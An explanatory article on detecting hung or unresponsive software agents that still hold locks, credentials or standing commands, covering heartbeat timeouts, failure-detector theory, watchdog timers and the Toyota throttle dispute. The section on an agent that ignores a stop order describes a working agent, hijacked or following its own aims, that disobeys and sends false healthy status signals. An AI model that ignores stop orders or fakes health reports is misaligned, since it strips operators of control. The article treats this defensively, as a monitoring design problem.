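# Detecting unresponsive automated agents that still hold control of actions

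## What is an unresponsive agent that still holds control?

An unresponsive agent is a program that no longer reacts to new input or instructions in the time its task allows, although its process may still be running. It becomes dangerous when it also holds control of something, such as a database lock, a credential that other systems accept, or a machine command that stays in force until somebody changes it. Designers of databases, trains and industrial controllers have faced this problem for decades, and it now also occurs in programs driven by language models. Airlines know a human version called subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot sits upright at the controls but no longer flies the aircraft.

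In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company has an AI agent correct the addresses in its customer database. The agent pauses the nightly backup, opens a transaction (a set of changes that the database applies together or not at all) and rewrites 4,000 rows. It sends the entries that make no sense to the language model that drives it and waits for a response, which never arrives. The agent's code sets no limit on the wait. A background routine keeps signalling every ten seconds that the process is up, and the dashboard shows "running". Meanwhile, the open transaction keeps a write lock on the 4,000 rows, so no other program can change them. The agent could also open new database sessions for the rest of the day, because it has a valid access token, a string that the company's systems accept as proof of permission.

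OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that people use through chat applications, had a fault of this kind. Its gateway, a long-running process, locked a session's file and then called a model provider. According to OpenClaw's fix for stale session locks, the call could hang indefinitely, for instance when an account ran out of quota midway, and the code that releases the lock then never ran. Checking whether the lock's owner was still running did not help, because the owner was the gateway, which was still running. The change log, with entries by Steinberger and Doshi (2026), lists a fix for this and then, on 17 February 2026, a correction to that fix.

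### Function and authority

From here on, "agent" means a program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It may or may not be driven by a language model. The monitor is the person or separate system that judges whether the agent is still functioning. Authority is whatever lets the agent's actions take effect or blocks others from acting, which in the example means the lock, the token and the pause on the backup. Liveness is evidence that the process is running, while progress is evidence that the work is advancing.

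The database agent shows liveness but no progress. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard, not yet reviewed by any standards body, for reporting the condition of AI agents. They note that an agent that sends its signals from a separate thread can keep reporting itself healthy while its main loop is stalled.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reviews one operator's record of 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in a personal-assistant system built around OpenClaw. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person discovered them by reading the output. Wu selected incidents in which the automated checks had stayed green, so the sample doesn't show how often such checks miss failures. Most of the incidents were not hung processes, since 13 of the 22 involved swallowed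 errors, skipped deployment steps or faulty diagnostic tools. The durations and the share of failures discovered by people are more informative, though they describe a single system.

A monitor needs to know whether the database agent is functioning and whether its authority can still have effects. An agent that has stopped functioning can still do harm, though people tend to assume otherwise, and the two questions need different evidence. The monitor has to judge whether the agent is functioning from its behaviour, which is hard to interpret when the program is silent. The agent's authority, however, leaves traces in the things it controls. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator can list every outstanding lock in a view called pg_locks, as PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* explains. The database also labels the agent's session "idle in transaction", which means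 that a transaction is open and no query is running, according to a definition quoted in a message on pgsql-general, PostgreSQL's general mailing list. Both checks work without the agent's cooperation, but they can't show whether the agent is hung or just waiting for a long answer.

Tokens are harder to trace. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on withdrawing such credentials, describes two designs. A token can be a reference that every receiving system must check with the issuer, which lets the issuer cancel it at once. Or it can be self-contained, so that the receiving system can validate it without contacting the issuer. Cancelling a self-contained token immediately requires an extra channel between issuer and receiver, which the standard leaves undefined, so tokens are usually given a short lifetime instead. The standard's cancellation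 request comes from the client that holds the token, and a hung agent cannot send it. The issuer may still cancel tokens on its own initiative, and a draft by Parecki (2026), *Global Token Revocation*, would let an outside party, such as an incident-management tool, request the revocation of all of a user's tokens.

If the administrator kills the agent's process, the agent stops functioning, and the database closes its session and releases the lock. But the token remains valid for anyone or anything that has a copy, such as an automatically restarted instance of the agent, and the backup remains paused. A status protocol would not change this. Under ASP, an operator can revoke a misbehaving agent's credential for sending status reports, but this does not remove its right to act on the database.

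### States that look alike from outside

Gosmar and colleagues write that "a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one." Other states are also hard to tell apart, partly because what a monitor can detect depends on where it is. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, uses the term gray failure for a partial failure that some components can observe and others cannot. For example, a machine answers pings and returns a success code from its health page while its memory is thrashing and its applications run very slowly.

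The table goes through seven states as they would appear in the database example.

| State of the agent | What the monitor sees | What authority remains | What a wrong diagnosis costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | Silence; on the same machine, a missing process | The lock goes once the database notices the lost connection; the token and the paused backup stay | Taken for slow: nobody resumes the work or the backup |
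| Hung | A running process, often with regular signals, and no new steps | All of it | Taken for slow: every other writer waits. Taken for crashed: a replacement starts beside it |
| Looping | Activity, new steps and rising cost, with the same steps coming round again | All of it, in active use | Taken for productive: the agent burns its budget and repeats its side effects |
| Very slow | The same as hung, until the step completes | All of it, rightly | Taken for hung: a forced stop wrecks valid work |
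| Cut off from the monitor | Silence, while changes keep arriving at the database | All of it, in active use | Taken for crashed: two agents write to the same records |
| Repeating old output | Punctual messages with plausible, outdated content | Whatever it held when the content froze | Taken for healthy: people and programs act on old data |
| Waiting by design for approval | No progress, perhaps for hours | Whatever it took before it asked | Taken for hung: a reset discards the request and the work. A hung agent taken for waiting: nobody intervenes |

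Intervening can do harm, as can failing to intervene, so "when in doubt, restart it" is a poor rule. OpenClaw's first repair added a timer that checked all locks once a minute and released any lock older than a set limit, five minutes by default. This freed sessions with a hung call, but it could also unlock a session in the middle of a long, healthy run. OpenClaw's *Align session lock hold budget with run timeouts* therefore extended the limit to match the time a run may legitimately take. Restarting can also destroy work. The same pgsql-general thread describes a web application that opened a transaction when somebody viewed a certain page and never committed it. Everything seemed to work until a restart, which erased all the data changes made since the transaction opened. Restarting the database agent would likewise undo its 4,000 corrections, including the good ones.

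Waiting for approval is the only state in the table that an outsider cannot recognise without being told. ASP has the agent declare it, and agents in a declared wait do not count as stalled. That seems right, but if the approval arrives and the agent hangs before it reports the change, the status server still shows a legitimate wait. It is better protection for the agent to release the lock before asking a person for approval, because it can then wait all weekend and do little harm. PostgreSQL's manual similarly calls it a bad idea to keep transactions open for long periods, and gives waiting for user input as its example.

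Agents that loop or repeat old output are deceptive in another way, because they produce visible activity. Loop detectors, which look for recurring steps, catch looping agents with mixed success. An agent can also send new messages with old content, and a language model may even invent the content, so fluent text arriving on schedule is weak evidence that the system behind it works. In Wu's system, a logging bug put an error page into a cache, and the model downstream turned it into a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis".

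### How authority outlives function

After an agent stops functioning, its authority can still have effects in three ways: the authority can block others, the agent's last command can stay in force, or a delayed action can take effect later. All three apply to the database agent.

Blocking is the easiest to observe, though perhaps harder than one would expect. A row lock stops other writers but not readers, so customers' pages still load and any health check that only reads the table passes. (If the agent had been altering the table's structure, the lock could have stopped readers too.) Programs that try to change a locked row wait indefinitely unless PostgreSQL detects a deadlock, a circle of transactions each waiting for the next. There is no deadlock here because the agent is waiting for a language model, about which the database has no information.

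PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults* lists several time limits, all off by default, and some would not help here even if set. The limit on statement length has no effect because the agent has no statement running. The limit on waiting for a lock makes other programs stop waiting but leaves the agent's lock in place. The limit on total transaction time, or the one on sitting idle inside a transaction, would end the agent's session. In GitLab's *Tune down idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*, engineers at the code-hosting company proposed cutting that idle limit from one minute to 15 seconds, partly to expose code that calls other services while holding a transaction open, which they regard as an anti-pattern. The database agent does this when it calls a language model, whose answers can take minutes.

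The paused backup differs because the agent has already issued the command. The backup stays off whether or not the agent is running, so killing the agent doesn't restore it. The same is true of a motor that holds its last set speed, a valve that stays open and an order that stands at a stock exchange. Each stays as the agent left it until somebody issues the opposite command, and to do that they must know the original command exists. This can be harder to discover than a held lock, which appears in a list of locks, because a paused backup may not show up anywhere until the company needs a backup.

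A delayed action is the worst of these because it comes after everyone thinks the incident is over. Suppose the administrator ends the agent's session after half an hour, and a colleague corrects the addresses by hand. Ten minutes later, the model's answer arrives. The agent continues at the next line of its code, finds its session gone, opens a new one with the token that is still valid, and writes its old corrections over the colleague's. At this point the agent has no fault in the narrow sense, but it is carrying out its plan forty minutes late, when the plan no longer applies.

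OpenClaw's developers fixed a small instance of this. Their old release routine looked up a lock by the file it protected, without checking who held it. Once a timer could take a lock away from a hung call, a second call could acquire it. If the first call then resumed, it could run its overdue clean-up and delete the second call's lock. Freeing the lock ended the blocking but made this late action possible. The fix made the routine check that the lock is the same one it took, and included a test that reproduces this sequence. Leases, which let authority expire unless the holder renews it, must also handle a holder that resumes late.

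### The agent that ignores a stop order

If the administrator orders the database agent to stop and nothing happens, the agent may be hung, or it may be working and ignoring the order. A hung agent does not read the order at all. It can be detected by evidence of lost function, and once its authority has gone, restarting it with a time limit on model calls may be enough to fix it. An agent that functions but disobeys, whether because an attacker has taken it over or because of its own aims, passes every test of functioning. Gosmar and colleagues concede that a compromised agent can send well-formed signals and false states indefinitely, so liveness checks alone will not detect it. It would also renew an expiring permission on time for as long as the issuer let it. An outside party therefore has to refuse or revoke the permission, and someone must then investigate why the agent acted as it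 did, because a restart may simply bring back the same conduct.

After ordering an agent to stop, an administrator can check for new actions in the database's records rather than on the dashboard. New actions rule out a complete hang, but they do not prove disobedience, because an agent can lose the ability to receive messages and still be able to send them. Release notes for a May version of OpenClaw (2026) describe such a fault in its connection to the messaging service Telegram, where outgoing calls hid the fact that the program had stopped fetching incoming messages. An agent in that condition would keep acting without ever receiving the order to stop, so it counts as unresponsive even though it looks busy. An administrator who cannot yet tell whether an agent is unresponsive or disobedient can start the same way in either case, by withdrawing its authority at the database and at the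 token's issuer.

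## What can a timeout establish, and how long should it be?

A heartbeat is a message that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A timeout is how long the monitor waits without receiving a heartbeat before it suspects that the agent has failed. In the simplest design, the monitor keeps a timer for each agent and resets it whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the monitor marks the agent as suspect, and it removes the mark if another heartbeat arrives later.

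Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds from noon and the timeout is 25 seconds. The agent crashes at 12:00:32. It sent its last heartbeat at 12:00:30, so the monitor marks it as suspected at 12:00:55, 23 seconds after the crash.

The expired timer establishes only that no heartbeat arrived for 25 seconds. A crash would explain this, but so would a congested network, two lost heartbeats or a machine too busy to send them. The length of the timeout determines how often the monitor wrongly reports a crash and how long a real crash goes unnoticed.

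### Why silence cannot separate dead from slow

If a network has no upper limit on message delays, no timeout can reliably distinguish a crashed agent from a working one whose messages are late. For example, an agent might crash at noon on Monday. On Tuesday it might work normally, but the network holds everything it sends after noon until two o'clock. A monitor that must decide at one o'clock has received the same messages on both days, so it gives the same verdict on both, and one of the verdicts is wrong. Waiting until three would settle Tuesday's case, but on another day the messages could be delayed until four.

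The best-known theorem in this area is about agreement rather than detection. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved it in 1985 in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. It concerns processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value, as database servers must when they decide together whether to install or discard a transaction's changes. No deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if a single process may stop without warning, even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. The model makes no assumptions about the speed of processes or messages. Processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they have no way to detect that another process has died.

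The proof follows groups that are still undecided, meaning they could decide either 0 or 1. Some starting position must be undecided. Otherwise, two starting positions that differ only in one process's value would lead to different results. If that process failed at once, the others could not tell the two positions apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that, from any undecided position, any waiting message can be delivered, perhaps after some others, in a way that leaves the group undecided. Repeating this step produces an endless run without a decision. No process fails in that run and every message arrives, but the protocol still has to allow for a failure that the processes cannot rule out.

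Under the model's assumptions, a monitor can't tell a dead process from a slow one. The theorem builds on this limit, although people sometimes cite the theorem as proof of it. A later result connects the theorem to detection. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) showed that processes can reach agreement with the help of a detector that makes many mistakes, as long as a majority of the processes keep working. Nobody can build such a detector without assuming something about timing, because it would make agreement possible where Fischer and colleagues had proved it impossible.

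Fischer and colleagues called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing; they did not conclude that such problems have no practical solution. A timeout relies on one such assumption, for example that a working agent rarely stays silent for more than 25 seconds. This is usually a safe assumption for a small message crossing a company's own network, but less so for an answer from a language model, because the response time depends on the question and on how busy the provider is.

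### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg describe a detector by two properties, completeness and accuracy. A complete detector eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, while accuracy limits how far it suspects working processes. A monitor needs both, because it could be complete just by suspecting every process, or accurate just by suspecting none. The strictest form of accuracy, that the detector never suspects a process before it crashes, is hard or impossible to achieve in many real systems. Chandra and Toueg therefore also define forms that allow mistakes for a time. The weakest requires only that, after some point, at least one working process is never suspected. In practice, this needs to hold only long enough for the processes to finish what they are doing.

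They also sketch how a monitor might stop raising premature alarms. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a process it already suspects has crashed, the monitor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that process. On many real networks, the premature alarms eventually stop. But the sketch never shortens the timeout again, so one afternoon of long network delays could leave the monitor slow to notice a real crash months later.

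The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. Chandra and Toueg's algorithms let a wrongly suspected process carry on. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the group may never reach a decision, but its members will never reach different ones. Isis, an earlier toolkit for fault-tolerant systems, made every suspicion correct by forcing wrongly suspected processes to crash. A monitor that kills an agent as soon as its timer runs out follows the Isis approach. For the database agent in the opening example, a false alarm would then undo 4,000 corrections.

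### Measuring a detector

A monitor that notices each crash an hour late is still complete. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) therefore proposes quantitative measures for systems in which delays and losses follow some probability distribution. Detection time runs from the crash to when the monitor starts to suspect the process permanently. Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false alarm to the start of the next, and mistake duration runs from the start of a false alarm to its withdrawal.

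A detector's accuracy needs two measures: the share of time it is wrong, and the recurrence time, which is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next. One detector may alternate between 12 seconds of trust and 4 seconds of false suspicion, and another between 3 seconds and 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many alarms. Recurrence time matters most if every alarm wakes an engineer, while the share of time matters more for a dispatcher that only skips suspected agents when it hands out work.

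Chen and colleagues also found two faults in the simple timer. The countdown starts when a heartbeat arrives, so an unusually fast heartbeat starts it early and makes a false alarm before the next heartbeat more likely. And if the last heartbeat before a crash travels slowly, the countdown starts late, so detection can take as long as the timeout plus the longest possible network delay, which may be far above the average. Their own method schedules each check in advance, at a set margin after the agent is due to send a particular heartbeat. At each check, the monitor trusts the agent if it has received that heartbeat or a later one. Detection never takes longer than the margin plus one heartbeat interval, however slow the network is. For a given heartbeat rate and limit on detection time, no other method is more likely to be right at a random moment. The basic version needs synchronised clocks,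 but a variant does not.

### A worked example

If an agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, the 2.5-interval rule in Gosmar and colleagues' draft protocol would give a timeout of 25 seconds. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats, independently of one another, and delivers the rest almost at once, a false alarm needs two losses in a row. With only one loss, the next heartbeat arrives 20 seconds after the last one received, before the timeout.

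In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the average time between false alarms is the heartbeat interval divided by the probability that a suspicion starts at a given check. Here a suspicion starts when one heartbeat arrives and the next two do not, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,100. Dividing the ten-second interval by that probability gives about 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

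One false alarm every 28 hours may be tolerable for a single agent, but a company with 100 such agents would get one every 17 minutes. Most would last about five seconds, until the next heartbeat arrives 30 seconds after the last one received. Raising the timeout to 35 seconds gives that heartbeat time to arrive, so a false alarm would occur only if three heartbeats in a row were lost.

| Heartbeat interval | Timeout | Losses in a row for a false alarm | Average time between false alarms, one agent | Same, 100 agents | Longest detection time |
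|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25 s | 2 | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 25 s |
| 10 s | 35 s | 3 | 117 days | 28 hours | 35 s |
| 5 s | 17.5 s | 3 | 58 days | 14 hours | 17.5 s |

The longer timeout makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer but delays detection by ten seconds. That is a very good trade for most office work, but the delay may be unacceptable for a moving machine. In the last row, sending twice as many heartbeats allows a shorter timeout with far fewer false alarms than in the first row. However, this adds traffic, and the calculation depends more heavily on the assumption that losses are independent.

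The timeout should also fall between two expected heartbeats. At exactly 30 seconds, the third heartbeat arrives after the timer expires about half the time, so lengthening the timeout from 25 to 30 seconds only halves the number of false alarms. Lengthening it again to 35 seconds reduces the number about fiftyfold. The same effect explains the odd heartbeat interval of 9.97 seconds in an example from Chen and colleagues. They require detection within 30 seconds, at most one mistake a month on average and correction within a minute on average, on a network with 1% loss and an average delay of 0.02 seconds. At their interval, the third heartbeat is sent 0.09 seconds before the deadline, which usually gives it enough time to arrive. With an interval of exactly ten seconds, it would arrive too late, and mistakes would recur about every 28 hours.

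How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how often agents crash. If each agent crashes once every 30 days, the 25-second timeout produces about 26 false alarms for each real one, so a new alarm is almost certainly false. With the 35-second timeout, which lets the monitor wait for one more message, about four alarms in five are real.

### When losses come together

All these figures assume that losing one heartbeat does not make losing the next more likely. Chen and colleagues note that this holds only if the heartbeats are far enough apart, and how far depends on the system. Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. A 25-second timeout then produces a false alarm about every 67 minutes for each agent, and a 35-second timeout produces one about every two and a quarter hours, so the extra ten seconds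 now only halve the number of false alarms.

Real losses can be more clustered than that. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes a week-long test in which a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan. Neither machine failed, but about 0.4% of the nearly six million heartbeats were lost. Independent losses at that rate would have produced about 23,000 separate gaps, almost all a single heartbeat long, but the researchers counted 814. The five longest gaps ran from 495 to 1,093 heartbeats, or about 51 seconds to almost two minutes.

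An outage of 51 seconds would block at least five heartbeats sent ten seconds apart, so each of those five outages would have set off a false alarm with a timeout of 25 or 35 seconds. At this link's loss rate, the calculation for independent losses predicts one false alarm in about five years with the 35-second timeout, but the link would have caused at least five in a week. It was a single intercontinental connection more than twenty years ago, and a network inside a modern data centre probably does better. But wherever losses come from outages rather than stray errors, the calculation will be too optimistic, and a timeout has to be longer than the usual outage to prevent many of the false alarms.

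An outage can also affect many agents at once. If 100 agents share a connection that fails for a minute, the monitor raises 100 alarms almost simultaneously. A single broken connection, or a fault in the monitor itself, is a much more likely cause than 100 agents crashing at the same time.

### The phi accrual detector

A fixed timeout suits one set of network conditions, but those conditions change. Chen and colleagues describe a corporate network that is busy during working hours and nearly idle at night, and suggest that the monitor re-estimate losses and delays from recent heartbeats. Hayashibara and colleagues' phi accrual detector also uses recent heartbeats, but it outputs a suspicion level that rises the longer no heartbeat arrives, rather than a yes-or-no answer.

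The monitor stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the experiments, and calculates the mean and variance of the intervals between them. It assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution. From this it works out the probability that a heartbeat would take longer to arrive than the time that has already passed since the last one, and turns that probability into a number:

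φ = −log₁₀ P(the next heartbeat comes later than now)

A probability of 10% gives φ = 1, 1% gives φ = 2, and 0.1% gives φ = 3. If the intervals have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, φ reaches 1 after 11.3 seconds of silence, 2 after 12.3 seconds and 3 after 13.1 seconds. On a network with more variable delays, φ takes longer to reach the same levels.

A φ of 3 means that a working agent's heartbeat would be this late one time in a thousand, if the assumed distribution is right. It does not mean there is a 99.9% chance that the agent is dead. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, a working agent would be this late about once every 2.8 hours.

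The assumed distribution is often wrong, because a normal curve fits late heartbeats fairly well but lost ones badly. With the 1% loss from the worked example, most intervals are close to 10 seconds and a few are close to 20. A normal curve fitted to them has a mean of about 10.1 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so φ reaches 3 after 14.5 seconds. Every lost heartbeat then triggers a false alarm, about one every 17 minutes for each agent, which is ten times the rate φ = 3 should give. Avoiding a false alarm after a single loss would require a threshold of about 12, which nominally corresponds to a false-alarm probability of one in a trillion.

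The measurements between Switzerland and Japan fit this picture. The number of mistakes fell markedly as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, which Hayashibara and colleagues attributed to late heartbeats, and again between 8 and 12, where single lost heartbeats stopped causing alarms. Above 10 or 11, detection time rose sharply. So the level is useful for comparing degrees of suspicion, but an operator should choose the threshold from recorded heartbeats rather than from its nominal probability. *ED FD* (Xiong and Defago, 2007) describes a revised detector that uses an exponential distribution, which allows for much longer gaps. With a mean interval of 10 seconds, φ = 3 corresponds to 69 seconds of silence instead of 13.

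Hayashibara and colleagues also ran Chen's adaptive detector on the same recorded heartbeats. The phi detector did slightly better when set to detect failures quickly, and Chen's did slightly better when set more cautiously, but the researchers warn against making much of the difference. The main advantage of phi is that several programs can apply different thresholds to the same number. In one of their examples, a program that hands out jobs stops giving new ones to a silent worker at a low level of suspicion, resubmits its unfinished jobs elsewhere at a moderate level, and removes it from the list only at a high level. With a single timeout, the program would have to choose one of these reactions for every silence.

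Current software still uses the method. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for distributed applications, implements the formula with a configurable threshold. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, from the documentation of a distributed data platform, notes that a slow or unreliable network raises the mean and variance, so the monitor waits longer before it suspects a member. The method is designed to adapt this way, but it also gives extra time to an agent whose machine slows down gradually, because the monitor comes to treat the delays as normal.

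### Silence, single operations and whole tasks

The silence timeout limits the gap between heartbeats, not how long a task may take, so the work needs separate limits. A task that may take two hours does not need a two-hour silence timeout, provided that heartbeats continue during the task.

A deadline for an operation belongs in the code that starts it. If the database agent had set a two-minute deadline on its call to the language model, its code would have regained control and could have closed the transaction, releasing the lock, without anyone having to judge whether the agent was alive. A sensible deadline is based on how long successful calls of that kind take. An expired deadline shows only that no answer came in time; the operation may still have succeeded. For example, a database can complete a write but lose the connection before confirming it, so an agent that simply tries again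 may write twice. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that callers report each expired deadline to the status server, because otherwise the information stays with the caller.

An agent can meet every such deadline and never finish, for instance by repeating the same 30-second call. A limit on the whole task catches this. In the draft protocol, an agent may declare a maximum duration when it starts a task, and the server may mark the task as timed out once that time has passed. Gosmar and colleagues advise setting the duration for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task, since producing images can take far longer than producing text. But a task that usually takes 20 minutes and sometimes needs two hours must have a limit above two hours, so a hang in the first minute could go unnoticed for about two hours.

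Only the limits on operations and tasks would have helped in the database example, because a background routine kept sending heartbeats every ten seconds. With a 25-second timeout, the monitor's timer never fell much below 15 seconds. In a phi detector, the suspicion level would have risen to about 0.3 by the time a typical heartbeat was due and dropped back to zero when it arrived. Chen and colleagues define detection time as infinite when a monitor never permanently suspects a failure, so it is infinite here for any timeout longer than the usual gap between heartbeats. More frequent heartbeats or a better-fitted distribution would help the monitor track the background routine, but not whether the work was progressing.

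## How can a monitor catch a system whose heartbeat continues after its work has stopped?

A monitor can catch such a system if the signal it receives depends on the work and stops when the work does. Engineers who build controllers for machines do this with a watchdog, a separate timer that acts, usually by restarting the controller, unless the software signals it in time. In the simplest design, a hardware counter runs down from a set value, and the software regularly resets it to that value. If the counter reaches zero, the hardware restarts the processor. This needs no help from the software, so an external watchdog can respond even when the system is unresponsive, according to documentation from CentOS, a Linux distribution.

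Suppose a processor controls an industrial oven by running three tasks, which are small programs that take turns. Every 100 milliseconds, one task reads the temperature, another calculates how much power the heater needs, and a third sends the latest result to the heater. The watchdog restarts the processor if nothing resets the timer for 500 milliseconds. Whether this protects the oven depends on which code resets the timer.

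### Which code resets the timer

The easiest place to put the reset is in a timer interrupt, a short routine that the processor's clock triggers at fixed intervals, whatever the tasks are doing. But if the calculating task stops running, the interrupt still resets the watchdog while the sending task keeps passing the old power setting to the heater, and the oven may overheat. The watchdog acts only if the whole processor stops or no longer responds to interrupts. The database agent's background heartbeat has the same flaw.

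The programmer could instead put the watchdog reset in the lowest-priority task, which runs only when the other tasks leave it time. The resets then stop if some task gets stuck in a loop and uses up the processor's time. A dead task uses no processor time, though, so the lowest-priority task keeps running and resetting the watchdog, which doesn't detect the failure.

The watchdog can catch a stopped task only if it depends on a report from every critical task. In the oven, each of the three tasks could set a flag when it finishes a cycle. Every 200 milliseconds, a supervising routine would check the flags, reset the watchdog only if all were set, and then clear them. If the calculating task stopped just after setting its flag, the next check would still pass, the one after it would fail, and the processor would restart within about 700 milliseconds of the task stopping.

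Small mistakes can make this design fail. If the routine forgets to clear the flags, a report from last week looks the same as a new one. If a task sets its flag at the start of a cycle, the flag shows that the task started but not that it finished.

### A restart must also end the last command

Restarting the processor protects the oven only if the heater switches off during the restart, which depends on the hardware. *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023), part of the software standard of AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, notes that restarting a microcontroller usually does not reinitialise the rest of the control unit's hardware. A heater relay could therefore stay closed throughout the restart and keep the heater on.

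The loss of the American spacecraft Clementine shows how much damage one persistent command can do. Clementine had mapped the Moon and was on its way to the asteroid Geographos when, on 7 May 1994, a computer problem caused a thruster to fire and use up all the propellant, according to NASA. Astronomy's *Feb. 19, 1994* reports that the thruster fired for 11 minutes and left the spacecraft spinning 80 times a minute. The National Academies attribute the loss to a software error and say that it emptied the supply of attitude-control gas, which turns and steadies a spacecraft. Their description is probably more exact than NASA's, since Astronomy adds that Clementine could still have reached the asteroid, though without returning useful data. The mission lost the flyby and the test of autonomous navigation planned for it.

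The facts above don't establish that Clementine carried a watchdog it never used, as engineers sometimes say. The long thruster firing could have happened with no watchdog, a disabled one, or a working one that some routine kept resetting after the rest of the software had failed. An ordinary watchdog could easily have acted within eleven minutes, but it would have saved the gas only if the resets had stopped and the restart had closed the thruster's valve. A separate hardware limit on how long a thruster may fire would not depend on either condition.

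### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

The best-known dispute over whether a watchdog might miss a dead task concerns the electronic throttle in Toyota cars. Software in these cars reads the accelerator pedal's position and commands a motor that opens the throttle, with no mechanical link between pedal and throttle. After drivers reported that their cars sped up by themselves, the American road-safety regulator asked NASA to look for a cause in the electronics.

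NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), which concentrated on the 2005 Camry, describes a hypothetical software failure that would fit the complaints. In it, the main processor opens the throttle but keeps controlling fuel and ignition properly, leaves no fault code and escapes the monitoring system. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a failure and found none. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of large throttle openings, but noted that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur." The U.S. Department of Transportation published a blunter statement from NASA's principal engineer, who said they had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations.

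This question came before a jury in 2013 in *Bookout v. Toyota* (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). The plaintiffs' software expert, Barr, had about 18 months of access to Toyota's source code. The slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe 24 tasks that should all run continuously. One, which he called Task X, calculated the throttle command, and another drove the motor to follow it. If Task X died, the motor task would keep using the last value, and pressing or releasing the accelerator would change nothing.

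According to Barr, changing a single bit in the operating system's memory could kill a task. Task X contained all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so its death would disable them. In one vehicle test of a task death, the set speed was 68 miles per hour, but the car passed 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped running. The watchdog restarted the processor in one case. In eight others, different mechanisms stalled the engine or cut its power, but in four of those only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 failures went undetected in at least one vehicle test. Some of the 15 were less dangerous than others, since many of these tasks handled things like the spark for a single cylinder, but a watchdog that checked every task should have caught them.

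NASA's engineers wrote that the lowest-priority task reset this watchdog, while Barr wrote that a timer interrupt did. Barr's list includes an "idle task" whose death went undetected. If that was the lowest-priority task, as the name suggests, his account fits the tests better, because the task's death would have stopped the resets NASA described. The difference hardly matters for Task X, since neither arrangement would detect its death. It would matter for detecting an overloaded processor, which can keep the lowest-priority task from running and resetting the watchdog.

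A more important disagreement is about memory. NASA's engineers could not demonstrate corruption of the software's internal data, and they counted on error-correcting hardware and duplicate copies of important variables to protect against it. Barr said that the main processor's memory had no such hardware and that NASA had been misinformed. He also said that the software kept no duplicate of the target throttle angle or of the operating system's critical data. If he was right, NASA's reassurance depended partly on safeguards that the car lacked.

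Barr's slides include Toyota's position only in passages that he chose to answer. In a deposition, a Toyota witness, Ishii, said that all automotive software has bugs and that the issue was whether any of them was "an important material bug." Toyota's expert argued that the system had layers of protection and described one of them, a check on the brake signal by a second chip, as a designed fail-safe. NASA's report also found several safety features guarding against large throttle openings, which gives the general claim about layers some independent support. Barr replied that the layers had gaps. The brake check needed the driver to do something first, and a driver who was already braking when Task X died had to take the foot fully off the pedal before the check would act, which few people would do in a car that is speeding up.

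The vehicle tests are good evidence that the watchdog and the other safeguards could miss a dead Task X. They provide little evidence of how often the task died on the road, or whether it died in Bookout's car. Barr thought an undetected death more likely than not in her case, but he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He said restarting the car removed the evidence, and NASA had also noted that nothing recorded the software's state before an incident. A clean inspection afterwards is therefore weak evidence for either side. Toyota lost the verdict and then settled, according to the headline of a post on a forum for hybrid car owners, *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case* (bwilson4web, 2013). The verdict was about liability and did not establish which task failed, if any did.

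Barr also proposed having the second chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said that the chip already had the inputs and spare capacity to do this, and that a restart at speed would cause only a brief drop in engine revolutions. Because this rule compares what the driver wants with what the throttle does, the chip would not need to identify which task had died.

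### Early signals, late steps and steps in the wrong order

A windowed watchdog restarts the processor if a reset signal comes too early, as well as if none comes in time. In the oven, it might accept a reset only between 150 and 500 milliseconds after the last one. If a fault sends the program into a tight loop that contains the reset instruction, an ordinary watchdog gets thousands of resets a second and never acts, while a windowed one restarts the processor at the second reset.

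The AUTOSAR standard has included windowed watchdogs since 2010, along with a software layer that checks the program in more detail. Programmers place checkpoints in the code, and the program reports to a component called the Watchdog Manager each time it reaches one. The manager can apply three kinds of supervision.

Alive supervision is for tasks that repeat. It counts how often a task reaches a checkpoint in a given period and compares the count with a minimum and a maximum. The oven's calculating task should report ten times a second, so the designer might accept nine to eleven reports in each one-second period. The standard also lets the designer tolerate some bad periods before the manager acts. If one bad period is allowed, a dead task can go unnoticed for just over two seconds.

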